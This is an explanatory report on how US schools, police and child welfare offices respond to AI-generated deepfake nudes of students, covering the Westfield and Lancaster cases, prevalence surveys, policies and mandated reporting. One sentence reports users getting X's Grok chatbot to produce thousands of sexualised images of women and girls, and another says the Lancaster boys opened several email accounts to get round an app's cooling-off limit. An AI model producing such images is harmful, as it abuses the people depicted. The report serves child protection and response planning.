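# How schools, local police and small agencies respond to harms from generative AI

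## Who responds when AI is used to harm someone locally, and how often it happens

Generative AI produces new images, sound, video or text on request. Most people use it for ordinary purposes, but some have used it against people they know. Teenage boys have made fake nude pictures of girls in their class, and other people have cloned a principal's voice or faked a threat. In the United States, the first people to respond are usually assistant principals, patrol officers and county caseworkers, few of whom are specialists. They have to work out what happened, what the law lets them do, who needs protecting and how to get the material offline. Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel (2024), writing for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, observe that schools are often the first to face such harms on a large scale.

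A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. Nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a person of any age, real or fake, shared without that person's consent. Sexual imagery of anyone under 18 is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and AI-generated CSAM includes fakes made from photos of real children. Officials and researchers have dropped the older phrase "child pornography" because children cannot consent (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*). A fake nude of a 15-year-old that a classmate passes around is a deepfake, NCII and CSAM, and each category has its own laws and reporting duties.

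### Westfield High School, 2023

Public attention to deepfake nudes in U.S. schools began with a case at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. *Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools* (Singer, 2024) describes the events in *The New York Times*, based partly on a lawsuit by one of the families. In the summer of 2023, a male student asked to connect with a 15-year-old classmate whose Instagram account was private. After she accepted, he copied photos of her and several other girls from their social media accounts, used an AI app to turn them into "fully identifiable" sexual images, and shared these with schoolmates in a Snapchat group.

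The school learned of the AI-generated nude images on 20 October, according to Hadero (2023), in *AI-generated nude images of teen girls spur families to push for protections*. Administrators quietly took some boys aside to question them. They summoned the girls by reading their names over the intercom, according to Francesca Mani, then 14, who was one of the girls named. The principal emailed parents that the school believed the images "have been deleted and are not being circulated". The district said it had notified the police at once and offered the sophomore class group counselling. Mani's mother, Dorota, said administrators had told her of one suspension of a day or two.

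Dorota Mani and her daughter went public and began lobbying state lawmakers and Congress. Within weeks, the town's congressman cited Westfield when introducing a bill to make developers label AI-generated content. Five months after the discovery, Mani told the school board that parents still had no official report.

Even in the Westfield High School case, the best known in the country, the number of victims is uncertain. Yané (2023), in *Officials*, reported that seven girls had been positively identified and that there were possibly more than 30 victims. A day later, Johnson (2023), in *Call for action at Westfield High School*, reported "at least 30" and said the pictures were posted on a website, whereas the lawsuit describes a Snapchat group. Totals compiled from news coverage therefore deserve some caution.

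### What a nudify app does

The boy in Westfield needed no special skill. Nudify apps and websites turn an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude or sexual image for a small fee. The face-swapping programs of the 2010s took expertise to use and gave uneven results, but Ding and colleagues note that someone with no technical background can now upload a yearbook portrait or a social media post and have a fake image within minutes. *From Celebrities to Anyone (2026)*, a study of people who make such images, cites an audit of 20 commercial nudify websites and concludes that the barrier to producing this material is now "remarkably low". People have also got general-purpose chatbots to make similar images. In December 2025, users of the social network X had its built-in chatbot, Grok, generate thousands of sexualised images of women and girls.

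For years adults have told teenagers not to send nude photos of themselves, but fake nudes are now so easy to make that a girl who follows this advice can still find one of herself on a classmate's phone. In Almendralejo, Spain, also in 2023, secondary school students made fake nudes of classmates from clothed photos. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice (2026)* uses the case to show the limits of safeguards that depend on who is using an app, since the girls in the pictures never used it.

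### The local institutions and what each is for

**School administrators** usually hear about an incident first. They can question students, suspend them, keep them away from the classmates they targeted, call parents and arrange counselling. They cannot get a warrant or make a company hand over account records. School boards generally make the final decision on expulsion. In Beverly Hills, California, administrators learned that five middle school boys had made and shared fake nudes of classmates. Two weeks later the board approved the expulsion of five students, though the district would not confirm that they were the same five. The victim may also be a school employee. Among 103 teachers who told CDT in 2024 that they had heard of a sexual deepfake at their school, 43% said it showed a member of staff.

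**School police officers**, often called school resource officers, are sworn law enforcement officers who work inside a school, in most places on assignment from the town police or the sheriff. An officer may hear a rumour in the corridor as a teacher would but, unlike a teacher, can then make an arrest.

**Municipal police** cover towns and cities. A **sheriff**, an elected county official in most states, typically covers areas without their own police department. Investigators from either can seek warrants for phones and online accounts. The police chief in a case at Issaquah High School, near Seattle, told Hadero that police had obtained several warrants. That case occurred in the same autumn as Westfield. **Prosecutors**, usually county or district attorneys, decide whether to bring charges. When the suspect is a student, the case generally goes to juvenile court.

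**Child welfare offices**, which many states call Child Protective Services, investigate abuse and neglect. In most states they focus on parents and other caregivers, so a picture that one 14-year-old made of another is not the kind of case they usually handle. Schools report such cases to them anyway. The Issaquah district told Singer it did so "out of an abundance of caution", but it reported only after a detective who was already talking to the girls' parents had raised the matter.

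Adult protective services investigate abuse and financial exploitation of older people and adults with disabilities, so they could plausibly handle a case in which a scammer clones a relative's voice to ask for money. People without a computer at home may go to a public library to file a complaint or ask a website to remove an image, though libraries don't investigate these cases.

Many of these institutions are tiny. In 2013 the US Bureau of Justice Statistics counted more than 12,000 local police departments and found that about half employed fewer than ten full-time officers. Keeping one officer on duty day and night takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs even without sick leave or holidays. A department of nine can put about two people on duty at a time, and it is unlikely to have a detective who specialises in examining phones. Larger forces employ most of the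 country's officers and police most of its people, so the typical victim may well live somewhere better staffed, but nudify apps work equally well in towns with small departments.

### How often it happens

Nobody has a reliable count of how often AI is used to harm someone locally. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report* that harm from AI-generated intimate images and fraud is well documented, but that data on how common and severe it is are limited. The figure that journalists and advocates quote most often for US schools comes from CDT's *Survey Research on Student, Teacher, and Parent Experiences* (2024). CDT surveyed 1,316 high school students and 1,006 teachers of grades 6 to 12 online between June and August 2024, and found that 40% of the students and 29% of the teachers had heard of a deepfake of someone associated with their school in the previous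 school year.

Those percentages cover every sort of deepfake, including harmless jokes. CDT also asked about types, and respondents could choose more than one. Among students, 18% had heard of a deepfake that was neither offensive nor damaging, 18% of one that was offensive but not sexual (such as a fake racist remark), and 15% of a sexual one. Among teachers, 11% had heard of a sexual one. 404 Media's *Schools Are Failing to Protect Students From Non-Consensual Deepfakes, Report Shows* soon misreported 40% and 29% as the shares who knew of an *explicit* deepfake, more than two and a half times CDT's figures for sexual ones. Real intimate images were still a more common problem than sexual deepfakes, and 31% of students had heard of them.

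CDT's 15% figure is the share of people who had heard of an incident, not the share of students who were victims or of schools that had a case. If one incident becomes known throughout a school of 1,500, every student there can truthfully answer yes. An incident that three boys keep to themselves would probably go unreported. False rumours are counted too. Teachers in larger schools were more likely to have heard of a sexual deepfake (17%, against 4% in smaller schools), perhaps because a larger school has more students who might make one and more people to talk about it.

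CDT repeated the survey for the 2024–25 school year. Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025), in *Hand in Hand*, report that 36% of students had heard of a deepfake of any kind and 12% of a sexual one; for teachers the figures were 27% and 8%. The figures for sexual deepfakes fell among students and teachers but rose among parents, from 7% to 10%. A three-point change between samples of about a thousand is near the edge of what chance alone can produce, so the safest reading is that the share of people who had heard of a sexual deepfake held roughly steady while the tools got easier to use.

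Journalists have counted incidents one by one. *More than 640 students have been targeted by AI nudifiers*, produced by the online publication Indicator with *WIRED* in April 2026, maps 88 school-related cases with more than 640 victims in 28 countries. The advocacy group Encode keeps a separate map of child deepfake incidents, which He and Billen (2025) describe in *Digital Exploitation*. Each entry on such a map rests on a news story with a place and a date, which a survey answer lacks. But a case appears only if somebody talked to a reporter, and the early ones came from places where families or officials were willing to. Singer points out that Westfield and Beverly Hills, both small and affluent, were among the first to acknowledge incidents publicly. Many of the articles behind the Indicator map give no number of victims, so the total of 640 omits some people even in cases the map includes.

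A rough calculation suggests that the worldwide map, which shows 88 schools with cases over several years, misses many others. The United States alone has well over 20,000 public middle and high schools. In 2024–25, 8% of teachers had heard of a sexual deepfake. If those teachers worked in about 8% of schools, and only one in four of them was right, several hundred American schools would have had a case that year.

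Police statistics would not fill the gap in the data. National totals of AI-related tips depend mostly on what online companies notice and report, and a picture that a boy shows around on the school bus never passes through those companies' systems.

Three other studies asked teenagers about themselves, and their results differ widely. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) is by Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse. Steel's *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (2026) surveyed teenagers through a commercial panel. The newest, Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), used a nationally representative sample.

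| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn | Teens within a sample aged 13 to 20, published March 2025 | Personally know a target of a deepfake nude | 10% |
| | | Have been a target | 6% |
| Steel | 557 US teens aged 13 to 17, January 2025 | Had a nude made of them with AI without consent | 36% |
| | | Have made a nudified image, of themselves or others | 55% |
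| Common Sense Media | 1,314 US teens aged 13 to 17, autumn 2025 | Have made AI sexual content | 8% |
| | | Have made it or know someone who has | 18% |

The gap between the 55% and 8% estimates of how many teenagers make these images is too large to reflect a real change in behaviour in under a year. Differences in wording cannot explain it either, because Common Sense Media found 8% using the broader definition, which included pictures of people in suggestive clothing.

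Recruitment is the more likely cause. Steel's panel company showed the questions to 9,098 parents, and 967 agreed to let their child take part. Families who agree to a survey about AI nudes may differ considerably from the nine in ten who refuse. Of the 936 young people who went on, 264 gave an age outside the 13-to-17 range, which suggests that the panel's records of who was answering were unreliable. Steel applied several checks for careless answers. Steel also treats the victim figures as a minimum, because the survey left out abuse by adults and because participants may not know how far others have shared an image. Those are fair points about victims, but they don't explain why so many participants said they had made such images themselves.

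The single-digit figures are more believable, but they have errors too. Fowler reports in *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them* that Supreet Mann, who led the Common Sense Media study, thinks teenagers may under-report behaviour that would alarm adults. Careless answers can make the figures too high, especially when what is being measured is rare. If 4% of teenagers had been targets and 2% of the rest ticked the wrong box, a survey would show about 6%, which is Thorn's figure. A fair estimate is that a few in every hundred American teenagers know that someone has made a sexual deepfake of them.

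European figures are higher. *Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools* cites an English survey in which 13% of teenagers had "experienced" nude deepfakes, which could include seeing one as well as being depicted in one. It also cites a Spanish study in which one in five young people said someone had made AI nudes of them before they turned 18.

Most schools may go a full year without a sexual deepfake incident. That helps explain why Stanford's *How Do We Protect Children in the Age of AI*, which drew on interviews with educators, found that the problem had apparently not yet overwhelmed schools. It also makes it easy for a principal to put off preparing for an incident.

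Thorn's most recent annual survey, *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), questioned 1,003 minors in November and December 2025. It gives no separate figure for deepfakes, which it includes in a combined measure of online sexual experiences, but its findings on whether minors sought help are relevant to what reaches the authorities. Of the minors who had experienced an online sexual interaction of any kind, 46% sought help offline and one in five told nobody. In the Common Sense Media survey, 48% of teenagers said they would be comfortable talking to close friends about disturbing AI-generated sexual content, 42% to their parents, and 13% to a teacher or school counsellor. In a school where nobody has complained, other students are the most likely to know of an incident.

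## Preparing staff and students before an incident

Because known incidents are rare at any one school, preparing for them competes with problems that turn up every week. The preparation does not take much. A school needs a written policy that names AI-generated images, one person who receives reports, a contact at the local police, some training for staff and a message to students before anything happens. A small police department needs at least one officer who understands such reports and knows whom to call for help.

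### What a school and a police department need

Schools already have rules on bullying, harassment and computer use. They add AI-generated images by name mainly to prevent a student who has made a fake nude, or his parents, from arguing that a rule against sharing nude photos doesn't apply because nobody took one. In *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?* (Banerji, 2026), Daniel Krause, the principal of Willowbrook High School in Villa Park, Illinois, gives a similar reason for his district's decision to define deepfakes in its cyberbullying policy. Illinois had passed a law in 2025 directing all schools to update those policies. *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025), a Stanford policy brief, recommends that states consider defining deepfake nudes as bullying. Almost every state already requires schools to have a bullying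 policy, so changing one definition would reach most of a state's schools at once.

The rule a school applies also affects the victim. In *Why Schools Need to Wake Up to the Threat of AI ‘Deepfakes’* (Banerji, 2024), Jim Siegel of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, says schools might fail if they treat a deepfake as a breach of the acceptable-use policy, which governs school technology, instead of as sexual harassment. A breach of the policy is an offence against the school, and the case can end with a confiscated laptop. If the school treats the deepfake as harassment, it has to consider the girl in the picture and whether she can sit in class with the boy who made it.

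Changing the rules after an incident can take most of a school year. In late 2023, Dorota Mani urged the Westfield district to address deepfakes in its policies. Banerji reports that the district added AI to its definition of cyberbullying in June 2024, about eight months after the school learned of the images. It adopted a policy on the acceptable use of AI in October 2024.

A policy also has to tell students whom to go to. At Buffalo Grove High School, also in Illinois, the principal has made one associate principal responsible for acting on reports. Kristin Woelfel, a policy counsel at CDT, told Banerji that an adult's first reaction when a student tries to report something can affect how well the student recovers. Few teenagers are comfortable reporting these incidents to a teacher or counsellor, so anonymous tip lines are useful. 404 Media's *No One Knows How to Deal With 'Student-on-Student'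 AI CSAM* describes two incidents, one in Pennsylvania and one in Washington state, that came to light through tip lines. A school with a tip line needs someone who reads it every day and knows how to handle a message about a fake nude.

The school and the police should also agree in advance on which incidents the police want to hear about and who does what. *A School Administrator's Guide to Addressing Deepfakes*, a toolkit from the Future of Privacy Forum's Student Privacy Compass, includes this step in its readiness checklist. In a department of nine officers, whoever is on duty when the school calls has probably never handled a case of this kind. That officer needs the number of the regional Internet Crimes Against Children (ICAC) task force, one of 61 networks that help local police investigate the online exploitation of children. Some small departments have signed agreements to work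 cases for their task force as affiliate agencies, so they already have a contact there. The others can find one in an afternoon, and it is better to do so before a parent comes in to report an incident.

Staff training can be short because most teachers will never investigate an incident. They mainly need to know whom to tell, how to speak to the student and what to do about the image. Woelfel notes that schools already have protocols for handling the image, such as asking staff and students not to save or share it. Cafeteria workers, bus drivers and coaches also hear about incidents. The Baldwin district in New York gave teaching and non-teaching staff three hours of media literacy training, but it covered how to judge information and would not by itself have prepared a bus driver to respond to an incident.

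### How many schools have prepared

Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes the most detailed study of this subject, which came out in May 2025. Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and Sunny Liu interviewed 52 people, analysed documents from four public school districts and coded state legislation. The interviewees included eight groups that provide online training for schools, nine employees of nongovernmental organisations, eight staff of online platforms and AI companies, six current or former law enforcement officers, two victims and the parent of a victim. The district documents, which concerned incidents at five schools, came from public records requests in California, New Jersey, Texas and Washington.

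The researchers concluded that most schools were not talking to students about nudify apps or training staff to respond to an incident. Schools that did teach students about online exploitation often began only after something had happened. In March 2024, for example, the principal of Laguna Beach High School in California convened a panel on privacy, consent to sharing and the use of AI soon after learning that at least one male student had made "inappropriate images" of girls. Few schools had a plan for the first hours after an incident. One training provider told the researchers that many schools have crisis plans for a shooting, but that the provider had never heard of a school with one for a nudify incident, or even for a real nude photo of a student.

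The researchers also linked this lack of preparation to mistakes. Some schools were slow to act on a tip or focused more on discipline than on the girls in the pictures. Some did not promptly tell the authorities, partly because staff did not know whether state law required a report. One victim wrote to school staff that she had been "unable to concentrate or feel safe at school", and that meetings with administrators were among the things distracting her from her work.

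The study is a weak measure of how many schools are prepared. The researchers could not interview any school leaders and spoke to only one teacher. They recruited people mainly through their own contacts or public contact details. They found the five schools through news reports, which may miss schools that handle incidents well. The training groups deal with many schools, so their views on preparedness are useful, but they also have an interest in schools wanting more training. Pfefferkorn bases her claim that "most schools" are unprepared on the impressions of well-placed people, and she says herself that no representative data show whether schools teach students about online exploitation.

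In September 2024 the research arm of *Education Week*, a news outlet for educators, surveyed a nationally representative sample of more than 1,100 teachers, principals and district leaders. Over half said their training on deepfakes was poor or nonexistent, and 7% called it good. The Stanford researchers cite a 2024 survey, possibly the same one, in which 56% of teachers and principals had received no training on deepfakes. They also cite CDT's finding that 62% of teachers had received no guidance on how their school handles intimate images, real or fake.

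Even the 7% may overstate how many respondents were prepared to deal with a fake nude. The *Education Week* survey covered deepfakes in general, including those meant to mislead, and 67% of respondents believed that a deepfake had misled their students. Some of those who praised their training may have learned to recognise doctored political videos.

Two years later, little had changed. In *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared*, Banerji (2026) reported in November 2026 that a new survey by the same research centre showed many educators were not well versed in the risk of deepfakes. Schools had meanwhile been training staff on AI for other purposes. Langreo (2025) reported in *Teacher AI Training Is Rising Fast* that half of teachers had attended at least one session on using AI in their work by autumn 2025, eight percentage points more than a year earlier.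 By November 2026 most educators had received some training, Langreo (2026) reported in *Teachers Pinpoint What's Missing in Professional Development About AI*. Learning to draft a worksheet with a chatbot does not prepare a teacher to respond when a student shows them a fake nude. Laird and colleagues found in 2025 that teachers and students thought training on AI was helpful, but that it had not kept pace with the known risks.

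CDT also found that schools where someone had shared intimate images without consent were twice as likely as other schools to have policies on it. EdCal's *Survey* (2025) quotes CDT's interpretation that schools write policies after an incident, not before. Westfield fits that account. But the data came from teachers, who are more likely to have been told about a policy if their school has had an incident. School size may also explain some of the difference, since larger schools have more incidents and more administrators to write rules. CDT is probably right that incidents lead to policies, but the effect may be smaller than a factor of two.

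British schools face a similar gap. Lucas (2026), in *Two in five heads deal with manipulated pupil images*, describes a survey in which 40% of headteachers said someone had misused or manipulated pupils' images or used them in a blackmail attempt. Fewer than half said their school's photo consent process addressed deepfakes. A school's website can supply the clothed photo that a nudify app needs, and parents who agreed to a sports-day gallery may not have considered that risk.

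None of these surveys included questions for police officers about their training. The Stanford study included six officers, too few to represent the country's thousands of small departments. One teacher in the study described next said she would report only to a school police officer "who actually did their work because not all of them do". This is one person's experience, but it suggests that staff notice which officers do their work.

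### What teachers say they would do

Wei, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *We're utterly ill-prepared to deal with something like this*, interviewed 17 middle and high school teachers from ten states in July and August 2024. They recruited 12 through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and five through their own networks. In interviews of about an hour each, they first asked what the teachers knew, then described nine reported cases at US schools and asked whether the same thing could happen where they worked.

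None of the 17 teachers knew of a case at their own school, but most thought one was possible, and several suspected that one had already happened without the staff finding out. Nearly all expected girls to be the targets. The teachers took their duty to report seriously. "It's not my job to investigate. It's my job to report," one said. They were unsure what came next. They listed principals, counsellors, police and social services as people they would tell, but were not always clear about the differences between them. One doubted that administrators would follow through and thought they might "sweep" the matter "under the rug".

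Teachers and students did not always know their school's policy. One teacher believed the school had a cyberbullying policy but could not recall what was in it, and was certain students couldn't either. Others expected that their schools had nothing covering fake nudes. Some said the subject had come up in training, so a few schools had begun to address it by the summer of 2024.

The teachers' most useful disagreement was about whether to keep or delete the images. Some would have stopped students from deleting anything, because they thought nothing would happen to the person responsible without proof. Others would first have erased every copy, including those on the phones of students who had only received one. Both responses are well meant, but if half the staff follow one and half the other, the school could lose its evidence while copies continue to circulate. One paragraph in the staff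 handbook can settle this in advance, and the school's lawyer and the local police should both read it before an incident.

Interviews with 17 teachers can show the kinds of mistakes teachers might make, but not how common they are. Wei and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for a study of deepfake nudes may know more about technology than other teachers. If so, the average teacher is less prepared than those interviewed. The teachers also described what they expected to do, since the researchers did not look for anyone who had handled a real incident.

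### The guidance on offer

Schools can draw on existing policies and guides when they write their plans. CDT has produced a model policy that covers both real and fake intimate images. Administrators can use it in student and employee handbooks, codes of conduct and notices to parents, according to the *Model Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) Policy for K-12 Schools* from the Association of California School Administrators (ACSA). Australia's national online safety regulator, eSafety, published a *Guide to responding to image based abuse involving AI deepfakes* (2026). The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that runs the national clearinghouse for reports of online child sexual exploitation, offers educators a shorter guide, *AI and Child Safety Online*.

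| Guidance | Help with the written policy | Help with the response |
|---|---|---|
| Student Privacy Compass toolkit | Checklist for applying existing rules on bullying, harassment, sexting and technology use to a deepfake | Response team, crisis plan, thresholds agreed with police, review after each incident |
| CDT model policy, described by ACSA | Wording that defines prohibited conduct, for real and fake images | Actions to take when someone reports |
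| eSafety guide | List of existing policies to amend, from bullying to computer use | Disciplinary measures, with routes for reporting and support |
| NCMEC guide | Points to cover in codes of conduct | Points to cover in protocols, incident response and staff training |

A small school short of time would do best to start with CDT's text, which it can adapt in a week and show to parents. The toolkit is more thorough but much longer, at over fifty pages including checklists. Its most useful part for a small school is probably a discussion exercise, which a principal could run in a staff meeting with the local police officer present.

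The exercise begins with a student who reports receiving a sexually explicit photo of a friend. Staff discuss how to support the friend and how to confirm and record that the photo exists without spreading it further. They then decide when to involve the school's lawyer and the police, how to question students without further harming the friend, and whom to tell. They learn that the photo may be a deepfake only at the fourth stage. This order is realistic because administrators often will not know at first whether an image is real, and the toolkit warns that detection software is unreliable. A plan that covers all intimate images, real or fake, lets staff begin at once instead of waiting for a technical answer that might never come.

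eSafety also advises schools to specify the consequences in advance, while noting that education and accountability can work better than punishment alone. British guidance concentrates on the child in the picture. SecEd's *Deepfake AI child abuse images spark urgent guidance for schools* describes step-by-step advice from the National Crime Agency and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, on what professionals should do when someone targets a child.

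The National Criminal Justice Training Center's *Addressing Children’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* introduces a further document, which the center distributes for school leaders and school-based professionals. A school officer and a principal can both work from it. National agencies cannot supply the local details, though, which are the associate principal's name, the detective's mobile number and the person who covers for each of them in August.

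It is hard to tell how many schools use any of this. Share My Lesson, a site where teachers exchange materials, has recorded 22 downloads of the CDT policy from its page *Model Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) Policy and Infographic for K-12 Schools*, but schools can also get the policy elsewhere.

### Whether to warn students about the apps

Pfefferkorn calls it "debatable" whether schools should warn students about nudify apps, because a warning could lead some students to try them. For that reason, she and her colleagues took no position on the question in the full Stanford report. An assembly would reach students who had never heard of the apps, and a single student could make fake nude pictures of a dozen classmates.

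Sameer Hinduja, co-director of the Cyberbullying Research Center, recommends in PBS's *Rise of deepfake cyberbullying poses a growing problem for schools* that schools update their policies on deepfakes and explain them better, so that students do not think staff are "completely oblivious". Woelfel hopes that students who hear about the legal consequences will be less inclined to make the images. The teachers Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly agreed that students should hear about the consequences, and many also wanted lessons on consent.

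Warning students about AI tools that make sexual images does less harm when more of them already know the tools exist. Pfefferkorn told Stanford in September 2025 that children can come across these tools in app stores, search results and social media advertisements. By that autumn, nearly a fifth of teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey had made AI sexual content or knew someone who had, and in December sexualised images made with Grok appeared on X, one of the largest social networks. Since then, a high school that stays silent has kept little from its students. The argument for silence is stronger for 11-year-olds, fewer of whom will have come across the apps, though some known victims in US schools were only 12.

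Staff can tell students that making a sexual picture of a classmate is abuse, even if the picture is fake, without advertising the apps by naming them or describing how they work. Pfefferkorn advises parents to say much the same at home, and to teach children that consent applies to images of people, including synthetic ones. Buffalo Grove's principal, Jeff Wardle, has prepared a presentation for parents that identifies the apps. With students, he plans to talk about empathy and bravery, and about telling each other "we don't do that here".

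Threats of punishment may add less than their advocates expect. Pfefferkorn cites a study in which a large majority of respondents under 18 already knew that making deepfake nudes of other minors is illegal. People the Stanford team interviewed said that some students assume an app is legal to use because it is on sale, and a plain statement of the law could change their minds. More students will receive such a picture than make one, and they will have a few seconds to decide what to do with it. Laura Tierney, founder of The Social Institute, which sells schools programmes on social media use, suggests that schools not only tell students not to share a deepfake but also give them a specific alternative, such as taking it to the counsellor if they are afraid to go to a parent.

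### Whether prevention lessons work

There is little evidence that such lessons prevent anything. Pfefferkorn listed the effectiveness of training among the open research questions in July 2025. Tierney said that teachers who use her company's curriculum report more empathy among students, but she sells the curriculum, and teachers who chose it are likely to see the results they hoped for. In Baldwin, where media literacy is compulsory from grade 6 to grade 12, superintendent Shari Camhi looks for students who say they think more critically about information. That is a reasonable aim for a media literacy course, but a student who can judge whether a video is genuine can still make a fake nude of a classmate as a joke.

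Newer programmes focus more directly on behaviour. Tech & Learning's *AI Deepfake Explicit Images of Students* describes ten best practices from the Online Child Exploitation Prevention Initiative, whose research-based guide focuses on goals such as knowing how to get help after seeing something frightening online. Lessons also have to reach students who would rather avoid them. One teacher told Wei and colleagues that many of her students skipped sex education once they found out what the class was.

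It would take a large, expensive study to test properly whether lessons reduce the number of students who make these images. Suppose 8% of teenagers make AI sexual content, as Common Sense Media found, and a course cuts this to 6%. A study would need roughly 2,500 students who took the course and 2,500 who didn't to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice it would need more, because students at the same school influence one another. It would also rely on teenagers to admit what they had done. Researchers could more easily measure whether students know whom to tell, and whether they would tell anyone, before a course and again several months later. A principal can do a rough version of this with one question on an anonymous form: "If someone sent you a fake nude of a classmate tonight, who at this school would you contact?"

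## Taking the first report and deciding whom to tell

A student who already knows whom to tell can shorten an incident by months. In November 2023, someone used an anonymous tip line to report that a boy at Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Pennsylvania, had AI-made nude pictures of other students. The school knew the boy's name from then on, but the police began to investigate only after parents came to them six months later, in May 2024.

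### The first 24 hours

The first adult to hear is usually a parent, a teacher whom a student trusts, or whoever reads the tip line. One Lancaster mother found out when she picked up her daughter from school and the girl was crying, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Two Lancaster students were charged with 59 counts of sexual abuse* (2024). She told the principal she would call the police if the school didn't. A teacher who hears first should listen without promising secrecy or asking to see the picture, and immediately pass the report to the person the school has put in charge of such cases.

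The teacher then writes down the report while the details are fresh, using the student's own words as far as possible. The note includes who reported the incident and when, the names of the girls in the pictures, the name of anyone the student suspects, the app or chat room, the account names and the people who have seen the images. The teacher records what the student saw on a separate line from what the student heard. The Lancaster tip, for example, was a rumour about a boy, and an administrator who knows that a tip is a rumour can look for someone who saw a picture.

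The note should not give a total number of victims. The Lancaster mother first heard of about ten other girls. Government Technology's *Parents to Sue Pennsylvania School District Over Deepfakes* reports that police initially identified 22 victims and had reached 46 by early November 2024. A month later the count was 60. A school that tells parents on the first day that it knows who was affected will probably have to correct itself. Westfield's principal took a similar risk in 2023 by telling parents that the school believed the images were gone.

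Staff must not photograph, print, save or forward the pictures, even to show the principal. Federal law treats a picture altered to show an identifiable child in sexual conduct as child pornography, which is still the statute's term, so a copy on a teacher's phone could itself be a crime. People who hold fewer than three such images have a defence if they promptly destroy them or report them to the police without showing anyone else, but relying on this would be reckless. In 2008 prosecutors in Loudoun County, Virginia, charged an assistant principal with possessing child pornography because he had kept a student's picture while investigating a sexting incident. A judge dismissed the case the next year.

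The police seldom need the school's copy of the images. In Lancaster, investigators found 347 images and videos in the records of Discord, the chat service the boys had used, according to the Lancaster County District Attorney's Office. A written note of an account name and a date would have been enough to point them there. Every extra viewer also adds to the harm. Some of the Lancaster girls later described in court the shock of having to identify their own faces for detectives, and they should not also have to do it for an assistant principal.

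The staff handbook may not say whether students who have the picture on their phones should keep or delete it. In that case an administrator can tell them not to send it or show it to anyone, then ask the police within the hour whether they want the phones left as they are.

Before administrators question the suspected boy, the police should have the chance to say whether they want to speak to him first. In the meantime, the school can keep him away from the girls without interviewing him. A guilty student who knows that adults are asking has time to delete his accounts, and a school that can't check a denial learns little from it. The head of the Lancaster school told police that the boy had denied the allegation after the 2023 tip, according to an affidavit described in Scolforo (2024), *A teen boy has been removed from school*.

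The girl in the picture needs one calm adult, who checks that she is safe and asks only what will help stop the images spreading. Many counties have a child advocacy centre, where a trained interviewer can take a child's full account once for police, prosecutors and child welfare staff. One Lancaster victim told the judge "how excruciating it is to bring these feelings up again and again". A lawyer for the families asked the school not to contact victims about the matter again without their parents' written consent. That rule is sensible for formal interviews but too strict for the first hour, when a counsellor may need to sit with a girl who has just seen the picture.

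The school should make its calls the same day, and it doesn't have to establish first whether the image is real. It should call the police first, because they can tell the school what to leave alone, and then the state's child abuse hotline. Next, it should phone the parents of every girl it can identify, before it emails all families and before the girls get home and have to break the news themselves. It should also call the suspected boy's parents, but only after the police have said whether they plan to seize his phone. The staff member who handles complaints under Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education, should be told that day too. Whoever makes the calls should write down the time of each one.

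### Mandated reporters and harm by another child

Teachers, doctors and many other professionals who work with children are mandated reporters, whom state law requires to report suspected child abuse to the authorities. In Pennsylvania they contact ChildLine, the state hotline, and a reporter who wilfully fails to do so commits a crime. They need only "reasonable cause to suspect" abuse, not proof. The duty is individual, so a teacher who tells only the principal has not met it. A Pennsylvania teacher must report immediately and *then* tell the principal, under wording that the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2474* (2026) reproduces. The school does not have to make more than one report.

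The definition of child abuse varies by state. For reporting purposes, Pennsylvania's generally excluded harm that one child did to another, except for six crimes that staff had to report whoever committed them: rape, involuntary deviate sexual intercourse, sexual assault, aggravated indecent assault, indecent assault and indecent exposure. All but indecent exposure involve physical contact, and none covers making or sharing a picture. A teacher therefore did not have to report a boy for making fake nudes of classmates, even if he had made them of dozens.

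Washington state's child abuse statute is broader, since it covers the sexual exploitation of a child by "any person". A teacher there can't decide against reporting just because the suspect is 14, but may still wonder whether a computer-generated body amounts to exploitation. A one-hour training course that uses abusive parents as its examples won't cover either issue, which helps explain the confusion over reporting duties that the Stanford researchers found.

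### Lancaster Country Day School, 2023 to 2026

The boys, then 14, collected images of girls from school pictures, yearbooks, Instagram, TikTok and FaceTime calls, and used an AI app to make the girls look nude. The app imposed a "cooling off" period between batches, so they opened several email accounts to keep using it. They traded the results in a private Discord chat.

In November 2023, one boy posted an altered image in another chat room, apparently by mistake. Schoolmates there could see it, and one deleted it and removed him from the room. That month an anonymous tip arrived at Safe2Say Something, a school safety tip line run by the state Attorney General's Office. The tipster named a student rumoured to have AI-altered nudes of other students and to have sent them through Discord or other apps. Tip line staff send such messages to local police or school personnel. A spokesman told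 Scolforo that they had done so in this case, but did not say which had received the tip. The district attorney's investigators established that the school had received it, and that it did not notify police or file a ChildLine report at the time.

More information about the same allegations reached the school in May 2024, and parents went to the police. The school filed a ChildLine report on 4 June but did not separately call the police. The Susquehanna Regional Police Department led the investigation because it covers the suspect's home, which was outside the school's township. Its officers seized his phone in August, more than two months after the parents' report.

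On 8 November 2024, most of the 225 students in the upper school walked out, chanting "Hear us. Acknowledge us. See us." Three days later a lawyer for the families gave the head of school and the board president 48 hours to resign. Both had left by the end of the week.

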